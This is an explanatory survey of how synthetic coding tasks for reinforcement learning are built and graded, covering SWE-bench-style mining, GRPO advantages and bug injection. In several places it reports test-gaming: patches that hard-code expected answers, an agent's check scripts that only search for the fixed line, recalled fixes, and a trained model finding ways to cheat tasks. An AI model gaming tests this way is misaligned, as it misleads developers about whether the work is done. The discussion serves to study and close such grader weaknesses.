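# Generating synthetic training tasks for coding reinforcement learning

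## What a coding task for reinforcement learning consists of

Synthetic training tasks for coding are programming problems that a program or a language model has wholly or partly created to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, software checks the result, and the training process updates the model to make the behaviour that led to good results more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can do the checking. Once someone has written tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do, no person needs to read the attempts.

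It is hard to find enough suitable problems. Public code repositories contain a huge number of past fixes and additions, but few are in a form that a machine can run and grade, so developers who want tens of thousands of problems now generate many of them. A generated problem is more useful if its tests catch wrong answers, its difficulty suits the model in training, and it resembles the work programmers do. If a model writes the tests, it also matters whether they are used to grade that same model.

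### The parts of a task

Take a small invented library that splits long lists into pages for a website. One of its functions works out how many pages a list needs:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page + 1
```

The double slash divides and throws away the remainder. With 21 entries at ten to a page, the function correctly gives 2 + 1 = 3. With 20 entries it also gives 3, but the third page is blank.

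The starting code of the task is the whole library with this faulty line in it. The statement is what the model gets to read: "A list of 20 entries, shown ten to a page, reports three pages. The last one is empty." The environment is usually a container image, a packaged copy of an operating system with the right version of Python, the other libraries this one needs and a program for running tests, so that the code behaves the same on every machine in a training cluster. Then there are the tests:

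```python
# fail-to-pass
def test_exact_multiple():
    assert page_count(20, 10) == 2

# pass-to-pass
def test_partial_last_page():
    assert page_count(21, 10) == 3

def test_short_list():
    assert page_count(7, 10) == 1
```

The first test fails on the starting code and must pass after a correct repair, so it is called a "fail-to-pass" test. The other two already pass and must still pass after the repair. They matter if a model tries the obvious repair of deleting the `+ 1`. Twenty entries then correctly give 2, but 21 entries also give 2, so the last entry disappears from the website.

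The last part is the reference solution, a change that satisfies all the tests. Papers often call it the gold patch, a patch being a file that lists lines to remove and lines to add. Here it replaces one line:

```python
    return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

The reference solution proves that the task can be solved. Other solutions are acceptable too, because the grader (the tests plus the scripts that run them and award the reward) never compares a model's code with the reference. Any patch that passes the tests earns the reward, normally 1 for passing everything and 0 otherwise. This includes a patch that passes by hard-coding expected answers, such as returning 2 whenever the input is 20.

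*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) set the pattern for this format. It paired issues (bug reports and feature requests) from the code-hosting site GitHub with the pull requests (proposed changes) that had resolved them. These tasks are much bigger than the page counter. On average, the codebase has 438,000 lines outside its tests, the issue runs to 195 words, and the reference solution edits about 33 lines. Most of the work is finding where to make the edit. The grading can be thin, since 60% of the tasks have a single fail-to-pass test, though a median of 51 other tests check that existing behaviour still works. The format has hardly changed since. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the parts of a task as a problem statement, a runnable snapshot of the repository, a reference implementation and a verifier.

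Before a task enters training, a script runs the tests on the starting code and again with the reference solution in place. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) keeps a task only if at least one test fails the first time, every test that failed passes the second time, and every test that passed still passes. These checks show that the code, tests and reference solution are consistent, but not that the statement contains enough information to solve the task. The solver (the model attempting the task) needs that information because it usually sees neither the tests nor the reference solution. For example, the page-counter statement doesn't specify whether an empty list has zero pages or one, so a hidden test that expected zero would fail a sensible repair that returned one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a worse case from the original SWE-bench.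 The issue reports that a function ignores one of its arguments, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

The harness is the software through which the model reads files, runs commands and submits its work. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 4 billion parameters with a harness of five tools, which read, write, edit and find files and run shell commands. An attempt ends when the model replies without using a tool, and the task's tests then run on the repository as the model left it. The harness mattered a lot for a model this small. Before any training, the model solved 8.3% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues, with an older and more elaborate harness and 37.2% with the new one. With the older harness, about 96% of its attempts reached the turn limit.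 A much larger model scored 66.5% with both. A solve rate, the share of a model's attempts that pass, therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a task may look too hard only because the harness is awkward for the model to use.

### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

A reward of 1 or 0 doesn't tell the training algorithm much on its own, since a pass on an easy task is no achievement. The usual remedy is to compare attempts with one another. In group-relative training, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in their DeepSeekMath work under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, a score relative to the group:

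$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group mean replaces the second network that older methods train to predict the expected reward.

Suppose the model attempts the page-counter task eight times and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two passes are 0.75 above the mean and the six failures are 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing each difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, for a pass and −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58, for a failure. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the passing attempts and less likely to produce the text of the failing ones, in proportion to these numbers.

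| Attempts that pass, of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

When all eight attempts receive the same reward, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The model learns nothing from these eight long attempts, which is why Kim and colleagues discard such groups.

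The rarer outcome gets the larger number, so a single success in eight attempts counts for much more than one of many successes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If the one success in eight came from a trick that fooled the tests, the trick gets the +2.65.

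The figures above come from dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of attempts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one less than that number, the other common definition, gives a standard deviation of 0.463 for two passes in eight, and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. Group size also varies. Kim and colleagues use 8 attempts on each of 32 tasks per update, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes 64 attempts on each of 16 tasks.

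The signal is also coarse. Kim and colleagues' training gives each attempt a single advantage, which applies equally to everything the model wrote in that attempt. If the attempt fails, a search that found the right file becomes less probable along with the mistake that caused the failure. These errors in assigning credit should tend to cancel out over many groups.

### Fine-tuning on recorded solutions

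The same tasks can also be used for supervised fine-tuning on recorded solutions, and much of the published evidence about task pipelines comes from this kind of training. A strong model, the teacher, attempts the tasks. A script discards the recordings whose final patch fails the tests, and a second model learns to reproduce the rest. This method is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard for training such models. In *Marathoner* (2026), for example, the teacher, Kimi K3, worked through 53,000 synthetic tasks in three harnesses and produced 40,820 passing recordings, which were used to train a model with 9 billion parameters.

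In this arrangement the grader is used once, as a filter, and the learner never attempts anything. In reinforcement learning, the learner trains on its own attempts, both failed and successful, and the grader scores new attempts throughout training.

A task is useful for fine-tuning if the teacher can solve it. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports an experiment in which the teacher went over the same pool of tasks four times, and the extra rounds added material only for tasks it solved at least once. For reinforcement learning, the learner must sometimes pass the task and sometimes fail it. A lax test also does more harm in reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning it only lets some bad recordings into the training set, but in reinforcement learning the model keeps making attempts against it, and each bad attempt that passes makes another more likely.

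A good fine-tuning result is therefore only weak evidence that a set of tasks would work for reinforcement learning, yet several well-known sets were released with this kind of evidence. According to *CodeScout* (2026), the work behind three widely used task collections, SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, relied on fine-tuning on recordings of successful attempts, whereas the DeepSWE and SkyRL projects trained by reinforcement learning. *SWE-Next* (2026), a newer pipeline, also tests its tasks by fine-tuning. Collections tested this way can still supply tasks for reinforcement learning, as SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym did for Nemotron-Cascade 2. But to judge what a task pipeline does for reinforcement learning, a reader needs to know which kind of training produced its main reported result.

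### What the benchmarks measure

Those headline numbers mostly come from three public benchmarks, whose tasks have the same parts as training tasks.

SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 real GitHub issues from Python projects a model can resolve. The issues come from the original SWE-bench, which professional developers screened for vague statements and unfair tests. The benchmark is now much less useful for measuring the strongest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve reliably, and finds material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the full 500. It also reports that every leading model tested could reproduce some of the reference solutions or statements from memory. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score. Papers on training methods still use it, with somewhat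 better reason, because they compare one base model before and after training, and anything the model had already memorised could affect both measurements.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) measures the same ability on larger changes. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the public portion rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

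Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete a whole job at the command line, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. Scores can differ greatly between versions. When Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 33.8% on it, compared with 83.8% on version 2.1. The maintainers have continued to remove and repair tasks since then.

### Why real tasks are scarce, and what "synthetic" covers

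Reinforcement learning on coding tasks needs tests that run, because the reward depends on them. Fine-tuning can do without tests if necessary. Jimenez and colleagues trained an early model on 19,000 pairs of issues and human patches, and they didn't require patches to come with tests because that gave them a larger set.

That requirement eliminates most pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues drew the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench from about 90,000 pull requests. Badertdinov and colleagues automated the process and started from about 450,000. About 153,400 passed the basic filters, which require, among other things, that the change resolve an issue and touch the tests. Only 21,336 became finished tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the original pull requests. Much of the difficulty is getting old software to run. A language model read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, but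 these worked for at least one task in only 31% of the repositories.

Automation has made mined tasks less scarce. *SWE-Factory* (2025) reports turning 269 of 671 issues into valid tasks at about four and a half cents each, and *GLM-5* (2026) reports building more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. Kim and colleagues mention Scale-SWE, a collection of 100,000 tasks that came from pull requests. But mining can't produce a task of a chosen kind and difficulty on demand in a project whose developers never needed that repair or never wrote a test for it.

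A task counts as synthetic when a program or a model made at least one of the starting code, the statement, the tests and the reference solution. The page-counter task could have come about in several ways. Perhaps a programmer wrote the faulty line, a user complained, and the programmer fixed it and added a test. Then everything is real. If nobody complained and a model wrote the statement afterwards from the fix, one part is synthetic. Or the library was correct all along and a program put the bug in, in which case the reference solution is just the original line. The finished package could look identical each time. Kim and colleagues compare ten pipelines, and five of them show the range:

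| Pipeline | Starting code | Statement | Tests | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | human | human | human | human |
| R2E-Gym | human | model | human or model | human |
| Scale-SWE | human | model | model | human |
| SWE-smith | human, then deliberately broken | model | human | human (the original code) |
| TaskPilot (used for FrogNano) | human | model | model, plus existing human tests | model |

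The rows don't fall into a simple order from least to most synthetic. SWE-smith damages the code but keeps tests that people wrote for their own purposes, while TaskPilot leaves the code unchanged and has a model write nearly everything else. The tests column matters most for the soundness of the grader. The table has no column for the environment because a model writes the installation steps for many collections of otherwise real tasks, including SWE-rebench, and counting those steps would make almost everything synthetic.

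## Tasks taken from real issues, pull requests and commits

If the page-counter repair were a real merged pull request that resolved a user's issue, the project's public history would contain every part of the task except an environment that can run the old code.

This method comes from SWE-bench, which covered 12 Python projects in 2023. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used it to build a training set. The team extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 projects but had to install the old software largely by hand. After about 200 hours, they had 2,438 working tasks from 11 projects, with nearly a third of the tasks coming from the data-analysis library pandas. Later systems mostly use a model to install the software.

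### One pull request through the pipeline

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) gives a count for every stage of a pipeline that covers 20 programming languages. The pipeline starts from GitHub Archive, a public log of GitHub activity.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Adds or changes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
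| Also has a linked issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| Repository passes the filters | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Runs, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Models rate the issue as clear | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 920 becomes a task.

A script can apply the early filters without running the code. The page-counter change qualifies if the maintainers merged it, its title or description mentions resolving the issue, and the project's licence is permissive. In common languages such as Python and Java, the repository must also have at least 25 stars (users' bookmarks) and 15 closed issues. These thresholds keep about 20% of the repositories but roughly 80% of the tasks, which saves a lot of installation work. For rarer languages, the thresholds are 10 stars and one closed issue.

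The script then splits the change into a test patch, which contains the files whose names include words such as "test", and a reference solution, which contains everything else. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, stores every earlier state of a project, so the pipeline can easily restore the code from just before the fix. Restoring the other software that the code needs to run is much harder, and the pipeline loses 93% of its remaining candidates at this step.

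A model acting as an agent installs each project by reading its files, running commands and retrying after errors. This takes about 25 turns and costs about nine cents per repository. To save money, the pipeline installs each repository only once, using the code from the newest mined pull request, and reuses the result for all the older ones. Installation succeeds for around 20% of repositories. Typical obstacles are the wrong compiler version, a missing system library, or a dependency behind a company login.

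Many of the remaining pull requests are dropped only because the agent gets too few attempts at installation. On 103 repositories that people had already worked out how to install, the best agent configuration succeeded 27.1% of the time with one attempt and 62.7% with ten. A fixed sequence of prompts succeeded 12.1% and 15.7% of the time.

Once the container works, the pipeline adds the test patch and runs the project's whole test suite before and after the fix. It keeps the page-counter task because `test_exact_multiple` fails before the fix and passes after it.

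Three language models then assess the issue, and the task is kept only if all three rate it clear enough to implement. This removes a fifth of the tasks, but probably not most of the unclear ones. When Badertdinov and colleagues compared a single judge model's labels with human labels, the model was correct for 83% of the issues it labeled unclear, but it missed about 90% of the issues that people had labeled unclear. Finally, the pipeline repeats the test runs and drops the 3% of tasks whose results change from run to run.

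Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), working mainly at Alibaba, lose far fewer candidates at the building stage in *SWE-Universe*. They filtered 33.3 million pull requests down to about a million and obtained a working task from 75.9% of those. Their agent prepares a separate environment for each pull request and must produce a script that fails on the broken code and succeeds on the repaired code. It can switch between the two versions to check its work, and it may write a new test if the original is hard to run.

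An agent can satisfy that condition without testing anything by having the script search the source file for the corrected line. A model therefore inspects each script during the build and rejects those that never run the code. On 320 trial pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 met the condition 85.0% of the time, or 77.8% when text-searching scripts were counted as failures.

### What people supply and what models write

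SWE-Gym and the original SWE-rebench keep the issues and tests that people wrote. SWE-rebench runs without manual work, so it can keep collecting tasks as programmers merge new changes. Badertdinov and colleagues also use the newest tasks as a benchmark, since a model can't have memorised a fix newer than its training data.

However, requiring a human-written issue excludes more than nine in ten of the pull requests with tests in the table above, because they have no linked issue. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) removed the requirement by starting from commits, the individual saved changes that make up a project's history. A model received the commit message, the code change and the output of the tests before and after it, and wrote the issue that a user might have written. Without the test output, the model tended to produce generic descriptions. For commits without tests, a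 model also wrote the tests, given the human fix. This produced 8,135 tasks, more than 2.5 times as many as issues alone would have provided. Removing projects that also appear in SWE-bench left 4,578 for training.

Training on invented issues seemed to work about as well as training on real ones. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned on 400 recorded solutions of each kind, the solve rates on SWE-bench Verified were 27.8% and 28.0%, respectively. That result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where an issue statement that gives too much information removes part of the problem the model is supposed to solve. One of their sample issues, about thumbnails in an image library, gives the cause in its title: calling `load()` before `draft()` makes `draft()` fail. A user who had only noticed a bad thumbnail wouldn't know that, and discovering it is most of the task.

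The second SWE-rebench measures this problem. Alongside its main collection, it includes more than 120,000 tasks from pull requests without linked issues. A model wrote the statements for these tasks from each pull request's description and code. Badertdinov and colleagues had a model compare 509 such statements with the reference statements from SWE-Bench Pro. It found some extra implementation detail in 23.0% of them and the explicit solution in 2.4%.

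Scale-SWE leaves even more to models. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use one agent to build the environment, another to write tests and a third to write the statement. The third agent needs to see the tests because they may call a function that doesn't exist yet, and a solver can't guess its name. The original pull request description is a poor substitute, since programmers often write it after the fix and explain what they did. To limit costs, the system builds environments for at most ten pull requests per project and tries each of the others in the environment closest to it in time. Six million pull requests yielded about 100,000 tasks. Four doctoral students checked 100 of them and judged 94 valid.

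| Collection | Starting pool | Finished tasks | Projects | Who installs the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 64,689 candidates | 2,438 | 11 | people |
| R2E-Gym | commits | 8,135 | 10 in the training subset | people, helped by scripts |
| SWE-rebench | about 450,000 linked pull requests | 21,336 | 3,468 | model, in fixed steps |
| SWE-rebench V2 (main set) | 29.5 million pull requests | 32,079 | 3,617 | agent |
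| Scale-SWE | 6 million pull requests | about 100,000 | 5,200 | agent |
| SWE-Universe | 33.3 million pull requests | 807,693 | 52,960 | agent |

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on recordings from three collections. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22.0% to 64.0% with Scale-SWE, 54.8% with SWE-Gym and 54.6% with SWE-smith, whose bugs are artificial. These results don't fully support their conclusion that real data works better than synthetic data, because SWE-Gym is the most human-made of the three and scored about the same as SWE-smith. Scale-SWE also draws on many more projects than the other two, which could explain its lead just as well.

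There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. Badertdinov and colleagues did not use their second collection for it. Chen and colleagues removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for a model with 30 billion parameters, then trained the model with reinforcement learning. Its score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench rose from about 32% to 42%.

### Rewarding likeness to the human patch

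All this installing is necessary only because the reward depends on running tests. In early 2025, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, tried to do without it. They gave a model the issue and the full text of the relevant files and asked for edits. Edits in the wrong format earned −1. For all others, the reward was the textual similarity between the model's patch and the human one, which a standard Python function calculates as

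$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of characters in matching stretches of text and $T$ is the total number of characters in the two texts.

In the page counter example, a wrong answer can earn a higher reward than a correct one. The human programmer's new line was `return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page`. Suppose a model writes `+ 1` instead of `- 1`. Forty of the 41 characters match, so the similarity is 80/82, or 0.98, but 20 entries still produce three pages. Another model might write `return -(-items // per_page)`, which rounds the division up and is correct for every list, but its similarity is only 50/69, or 0.72. The surrounding lines of a real patch would raise both similarities, but the wrong answer's would still be higher.

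In exchange, the method can use almost any pull request. Wei and colleagues collected 24 million, kept about 11 million after filtering, and selected training problems from these without building any environments. Given the right files and one attempt, the trained 70-billion-parameter model repaired 34.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29.6% for a fine-tuned version and 5.4% for the original. Much of the gain over the original came from learning the answer format, since only 12.2% of the original model's answers were correctly formatted.

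The better-known result, 41.0%, required 500 candidate patches per problem, with generated tests to help choose among them. With 20 candidates, the score was 33.6%. Running code was therefore still useful for picking a good patch, even though the training reward didn't depend on it. The team also tried rewarding only exact matches with the human patch, but the average reward stayed near zero because a fix can be written in so many ways. They acknowledge that rewarding textual similarity may discourage solutions that work equally well, and that their model never learns from interacting with the repository.

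The later pipelines went back to using tests as the reward. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) reports that DeepSWE, an agent trained with the test suite as its only reward, solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per problem. This is slightly higher than SWE-RL's score with 500 candidates, but the two agents used different base models and harnesses, so the difference can't be attributed to the reward alone.

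### Current practice in the Beam report

The *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026 describes in detail how Reflection, Beam's developer, prepared mined tasks for a large training run. Reflection combined its own mined tasks with purchased ones and with open collections, including SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. The open collections were useful early on but needed heavy filtering before they suited a strong model.

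As in SWE-Universe, an agent starts from the code before the change, works out how to install it and writes the grader. Reflection repeats the before-and-after check separately, then submits the task through the same process that training will use, because a task that works on the machine that built it can still break under the training cluster's memory limits.

Models next check the statement, the tests and the reference solution. They look for statements that leak the answer or depend on a discussion the solver can't see, and for graders that hide failures. A reflection step rewrites the statements it can repair, and the models assess them again. A model then reviews the task more strictly without seeing the reference solution, so that it doesn't treat information from the human fix as obvious. It judges whether the solver could know every tested requirement, whether the tests enforce the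 requested behaviour, and whether a trivial solution could pass. Each question is put to a model three times, and a single unfavourable answer removes the task.

Two further audits involve writing code. One agent looks for ambiguity by writing a different solution that fits the statement and checking whether the tests reject it. This check would expose the hidden page-counter test that expects zero pages for an empty list. Another agent lists what the statement requires before it sees the tests, then tries to pass the tests with an incomplete solution.

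Reflection also removed sound tasks that a reference model already solved reliably, limited repeated versions of the same change and balanced the programming languages. Across programming, mathematics and other subjects, these methods reduced several million candidates to nearly one million. Filtering continued during training. Reflection could remove a task if Beam found a way to cheat on it, and if every attempt in a group failed, a model checked whether the task was hard or broken.

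### The case for mining, and its limits

The main attraction of a mined task is that somebody wanted the change enough to write it and somebody else accepted it. Real bugs also seem to be more varied. Zhao and colleagues used a model to sort bugs into ten types. SWE-smith's artificial bugs were heavily weighted towards faulty logic, while Scale-SWE's real ones were spread more evenly and included more cases where two parts of a program had mismatched interfaces or inconsistent state.

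Because of filtering, mined tasks over-represent small, well-tested changes in projects that are easy to install. R2E-Gym accepts only commits that edit at most 100 lines across five files, not counting tests, and the original SWE-rebench allows up to 15 files. In SWE-rebench's second version, the median task changes 34 lines in three files.

The tests can also reject correct solutions, because programmers write them for their own solution. If the page-counter programmer had also renamed the function `page_count` to `count_pages`, the new test would call `count_pages`, and a solver who correctly repaired `page_count` would fail. Badertdinov and colleagues found such hidden naming requirements when they ran seven models on 300 of their tasks. They now supply the names and signatures that the tests use, and a model labels tasks with this or similar defects. Among tasks of similar size and language,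 Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of those without a defect label within three attempts, but only 4% of those with one. In training, most of the defective tasks would produce only failures, and so no learning signal.

The answer to a mined task is often public as well. If the container includes the project's full Git history, the solver can look up the later commit that fixed the bug. Zhao and colleagues delete everything after the starting commit, including tags and logs, and Reflection also cleans its copies. Deleting the history doesn't help if the model remembers the fix from earlier training on public code, because it can then get the full reward without practicing how to find the bug. OpenAI found that leading models remembered the fixes for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

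Finally, much programming work never gets into the pool. *daVinci-Env* (2026) excludes pull requests that aren't linked to an issue with a description, and *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a collection for less common languages, excludes pull requests linked to several issues. Using the pull request's own text recovers some of this work and produced 90,571 of the SWE-Universe tasks. Other gaps are harder to fill. The second SWE-rebench can't include systems that need several services or an external database, because each task has to fit in one container. Some work may also leave no commit to mine, such as tracing a fault to a customer's settings.

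Since installation takes the most work, developers have begun to make more than one task from each environment. Kim and colleagues take repository snapshots from SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE and have a model invent new tasks in them. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses SWE-smith to break the working code in environments that were already built. Developers can also put an old bug back into the current version of a project, which preserves a real human mistake without requiring them to install software from several years ago.

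## Tasks made by breaking working code

A task can be made by breaking code that passes its tests. Putting an old bug back into a current project is one way to do this. The environment already runs, and the original code is a known solution. If the change makes at least one test fail, all that remains is to write the task statement.

Researchers were planting bugs in programs well before they used such bugs to train coding models. *WitnessGym* (2026) lists LAVA and EvilCoder, two systems from 2016 that inserted security flaws, and FixReverter, a 2022 system that applied patterns from past fixes at new places in the code. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) used the idea to make 50,137 training tasks from 128 Python projects, for about $1,360 and 20 hours of one person's work. Tasks from the same project share one container image, so the collection needs only 295 gigabytes of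 storage. They estimate that a separate image for each task would require 50 to 150 terabytes.

### One bug from edit to issue text

Suppose the page-counter library also has a function that picks out the entries for one page:

```python
def page_items(items, page, per_page):
    if page < 1:
        page = 1
    start = (page - 1) * per_page
    return items[start:start + per_page]
```

A program parses this into a syntax tree, a structured form of the code in which the `if` and the line under it make up one branch. It then applies a rule, in this case "remove a conditional", and turns the tree back into text:

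```python
def page_items(items, page, per_page):
    start = (page - 1) * per_page
    return items[start:start + per_page]
```

Next, the pipeline runs the project's tests. Most of them ask for ordinary pages and still pass, but one asks for page zero:

```python
def test_page_zero_shows_first_page():
    assert page_items(list("abcde"), 0, 2) == ["a", "b"]
```

The value of `start` is now −2. Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so the slice runs from the second-last entry to the beginning and is empty. The test fails, and the pipeline keeps the bug. If no test had covered page zero, the pipeline would have discarded it.

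Finally, a language model writes an issue from the edit, the failing test and the test output: "Page 0 comes back empty. With five entries, two to a page, it used to show the first two." The reference solution restores the two deleted lines.

### The methods in SWE-smith

Yang and colleagues made bugs in five ways. The cost in the table covers making the bug, including failed attempts. Writing the issue adds about 2.5 cents. The difficulty score comes from a model they trained on human estimates of how long a repair takes, where 1 means under 15 minutes and 9 means over an hour. SWE-bench Verified averages 4.0 on this scale. The last column gives a small model's score on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on solutions to one type of task.

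| Method | Candidates that break a test | Cost per usable bug | Tasks | Median lines edited | Difficulty | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edit | 40.2% | none | 15,641 | 5 | 3.6 | 8.6% |
| Model asked for a bug | 56.0% | 0.7¢ | 17,887 | 3 | 3.3 | 5.7% |
| Model rewrites a function | 35.0% | 11¢ | 4,173 | 24 | 5.3 | 8.8% |
| Reverted pull request | 33.8% | 16¢ | 2,344 | 14 | 4.9 | 9.2% |
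| Combined bugs | 96.9% | none extra | 10,092 | 11 | 5.7 | not tested |

The rule-based edits use 13 rules, including removing a loop, changing an operator and shifting a constant by one. Swapping the two halves of an if/else broke a test about half the time, but reordering the methods in a class did so only 2% of the time, since their order rarely matters in Python.

Yang and colleagues asked a model to add a bug to a working function and gave it three suggestions picked at random from a list, such as an off-by-one error or a mishandled edge case. They also had to forbid comments pointing to the bug, which the model tended to add. The random suggestions didn't produce much variety. In spot checks, most of the bugs were simple assignment mistakes, such as storing two values in each other's variables.

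For the rewrites, the model was shown the file with the body of one function removed and asked to write the missing code. The instructions didn't mention bugs, so a rewrite became a task only when it failed a test that the original passed.

Reverting a pull request line by line usually fails, often because the repaired code has moved or the lines around it have changed. A model is therefore given the old change and the current file, and rewrites the file as if the change had never happened. This is the most expensive method because the model has to write out whole files.

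Combining bugs means applying two to five rule-based or model-made bugs at once, in one file or neighbouring files. The yield is high because each of these bugs has already broken a test on its own.

To compare the methods, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 1,000 tasks of each of four types, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful attempts per type. The scores have a margin of error of about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the only clear finding is that the bugs made on request gave worse results. The rule-based bugs, which were free, did about as well as the reverted pull requests, which cost 16 cents each. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the rule-based bugs were rated nearly as easy as the requested ones. The requested bugs' lack of variety is a more likely reason.

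In their main experiment, a model with 32 billion parameters improved by 33 points, to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, after fine-tuning on 5,016 recordings.

Injected bugs can also reach parts of a project that mined tasks don't. In the web framework Flask, 267 bugs made on request together broke 422 of the 474 tests. The 11 SWE-bench tasks from Flask involve 207 tests, but their bugs break only 15 of them. Most tests in a well-kept project check behaviour that has always worked, so there is no past fix to mine.

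### Deliberate and accidental bugs

Programmers usually break code by accident, while trying to do something else. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this with a method they call FeatAdd. They took the environments from SWE-smith and told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to choose a new feature for the project and implement it across at least two files without breaking anything. If the agent broke an existing test anyway, they kept the result as a task; otherwise, they had it keep changing the code until a test failed.

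For comparison, they told the same agent to plant subtle bugs that a programmer could find only with a debugger. They call this method BugInstruct.

| | SWE-smith | BugInstruct (deliberate) | FeatAdd (accidental) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing files edited, on average | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| New files created, on average | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Lines of code | 9 | 15 | 207 |
| Lines of documentation | 4 | 6 | 233 |
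| Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Solved by GPT-5 | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Score of a 32B model after more fine-tuning | 50.5% | 49.9% | 51.9% |

The accidental bugs come with far larger changes, although about half of the files in those changes are new and half of the lines are documentation. The accidental bugs are also spread more evenly over ten bug types than SWE-smith's. BugInstruct's bugs mostly involve stale state or data that two parts of a program share by mistake.

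However, some of the accidental bugs aren't really bugs. In one sample task, from the fake-data library Faker, the agent had added a new category of data, and a test failed because it compared the list of categories with a fixed list. The issue describes the extra category as a bug. In another, from the syntax highlighter Pygments, a test failed because the colour contrast had improved and no longer matched a stored value. A programmer who wanted these changes would update the tests, but the grader rewards a solver for undoing the changes. Tasks like these probably account for part of the low solve rate.

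Sonwane and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified after they fine-tuned it on 5,621 recordings from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. They then added about 1,200 recordings of one type at a time. Deliberate bugs from BugInstruct gave no improvement, more SWE-smith recordings gave 0.7 points, and accidental bugs gave two points. The advantage of accidental bugs over SWE-smith's is about seven of the 500 benchmark tasks, averaged over three runs. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on the accidental bugs lowered its score slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%. These results only weakly support the claim that accidental bugs make better training data.

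Sonwane and colleagues also used the accidental bugs for reinforcement learning, with 25 updates of 64 tasks each and eight attempts per task. This raised the larger model's score from 49.9% to 52.4% and the smaller one's from 41.1% to 42.2%. They didn't run reinforcement learning on deliberate bugs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether accidental bugs work better.

The supply of accidental bugs also depends on the agent making mistakes. Sonwane and colleagues point out that a stronger agent may stop breaking tests when it adds features. They suggest having the model in training make the bugs instead.

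### Carrying an issue into another project

Another way to get realistic bugs is to copy them from other projects. Similar programs tend to have similar faults, so a bug that a user reported in one pagination library might make sense in another. *SWE-Mirror* (Wang, Zan et al., 2025) used this idea to recreate issues from across GitHub in 40 projects that were already set up to run.

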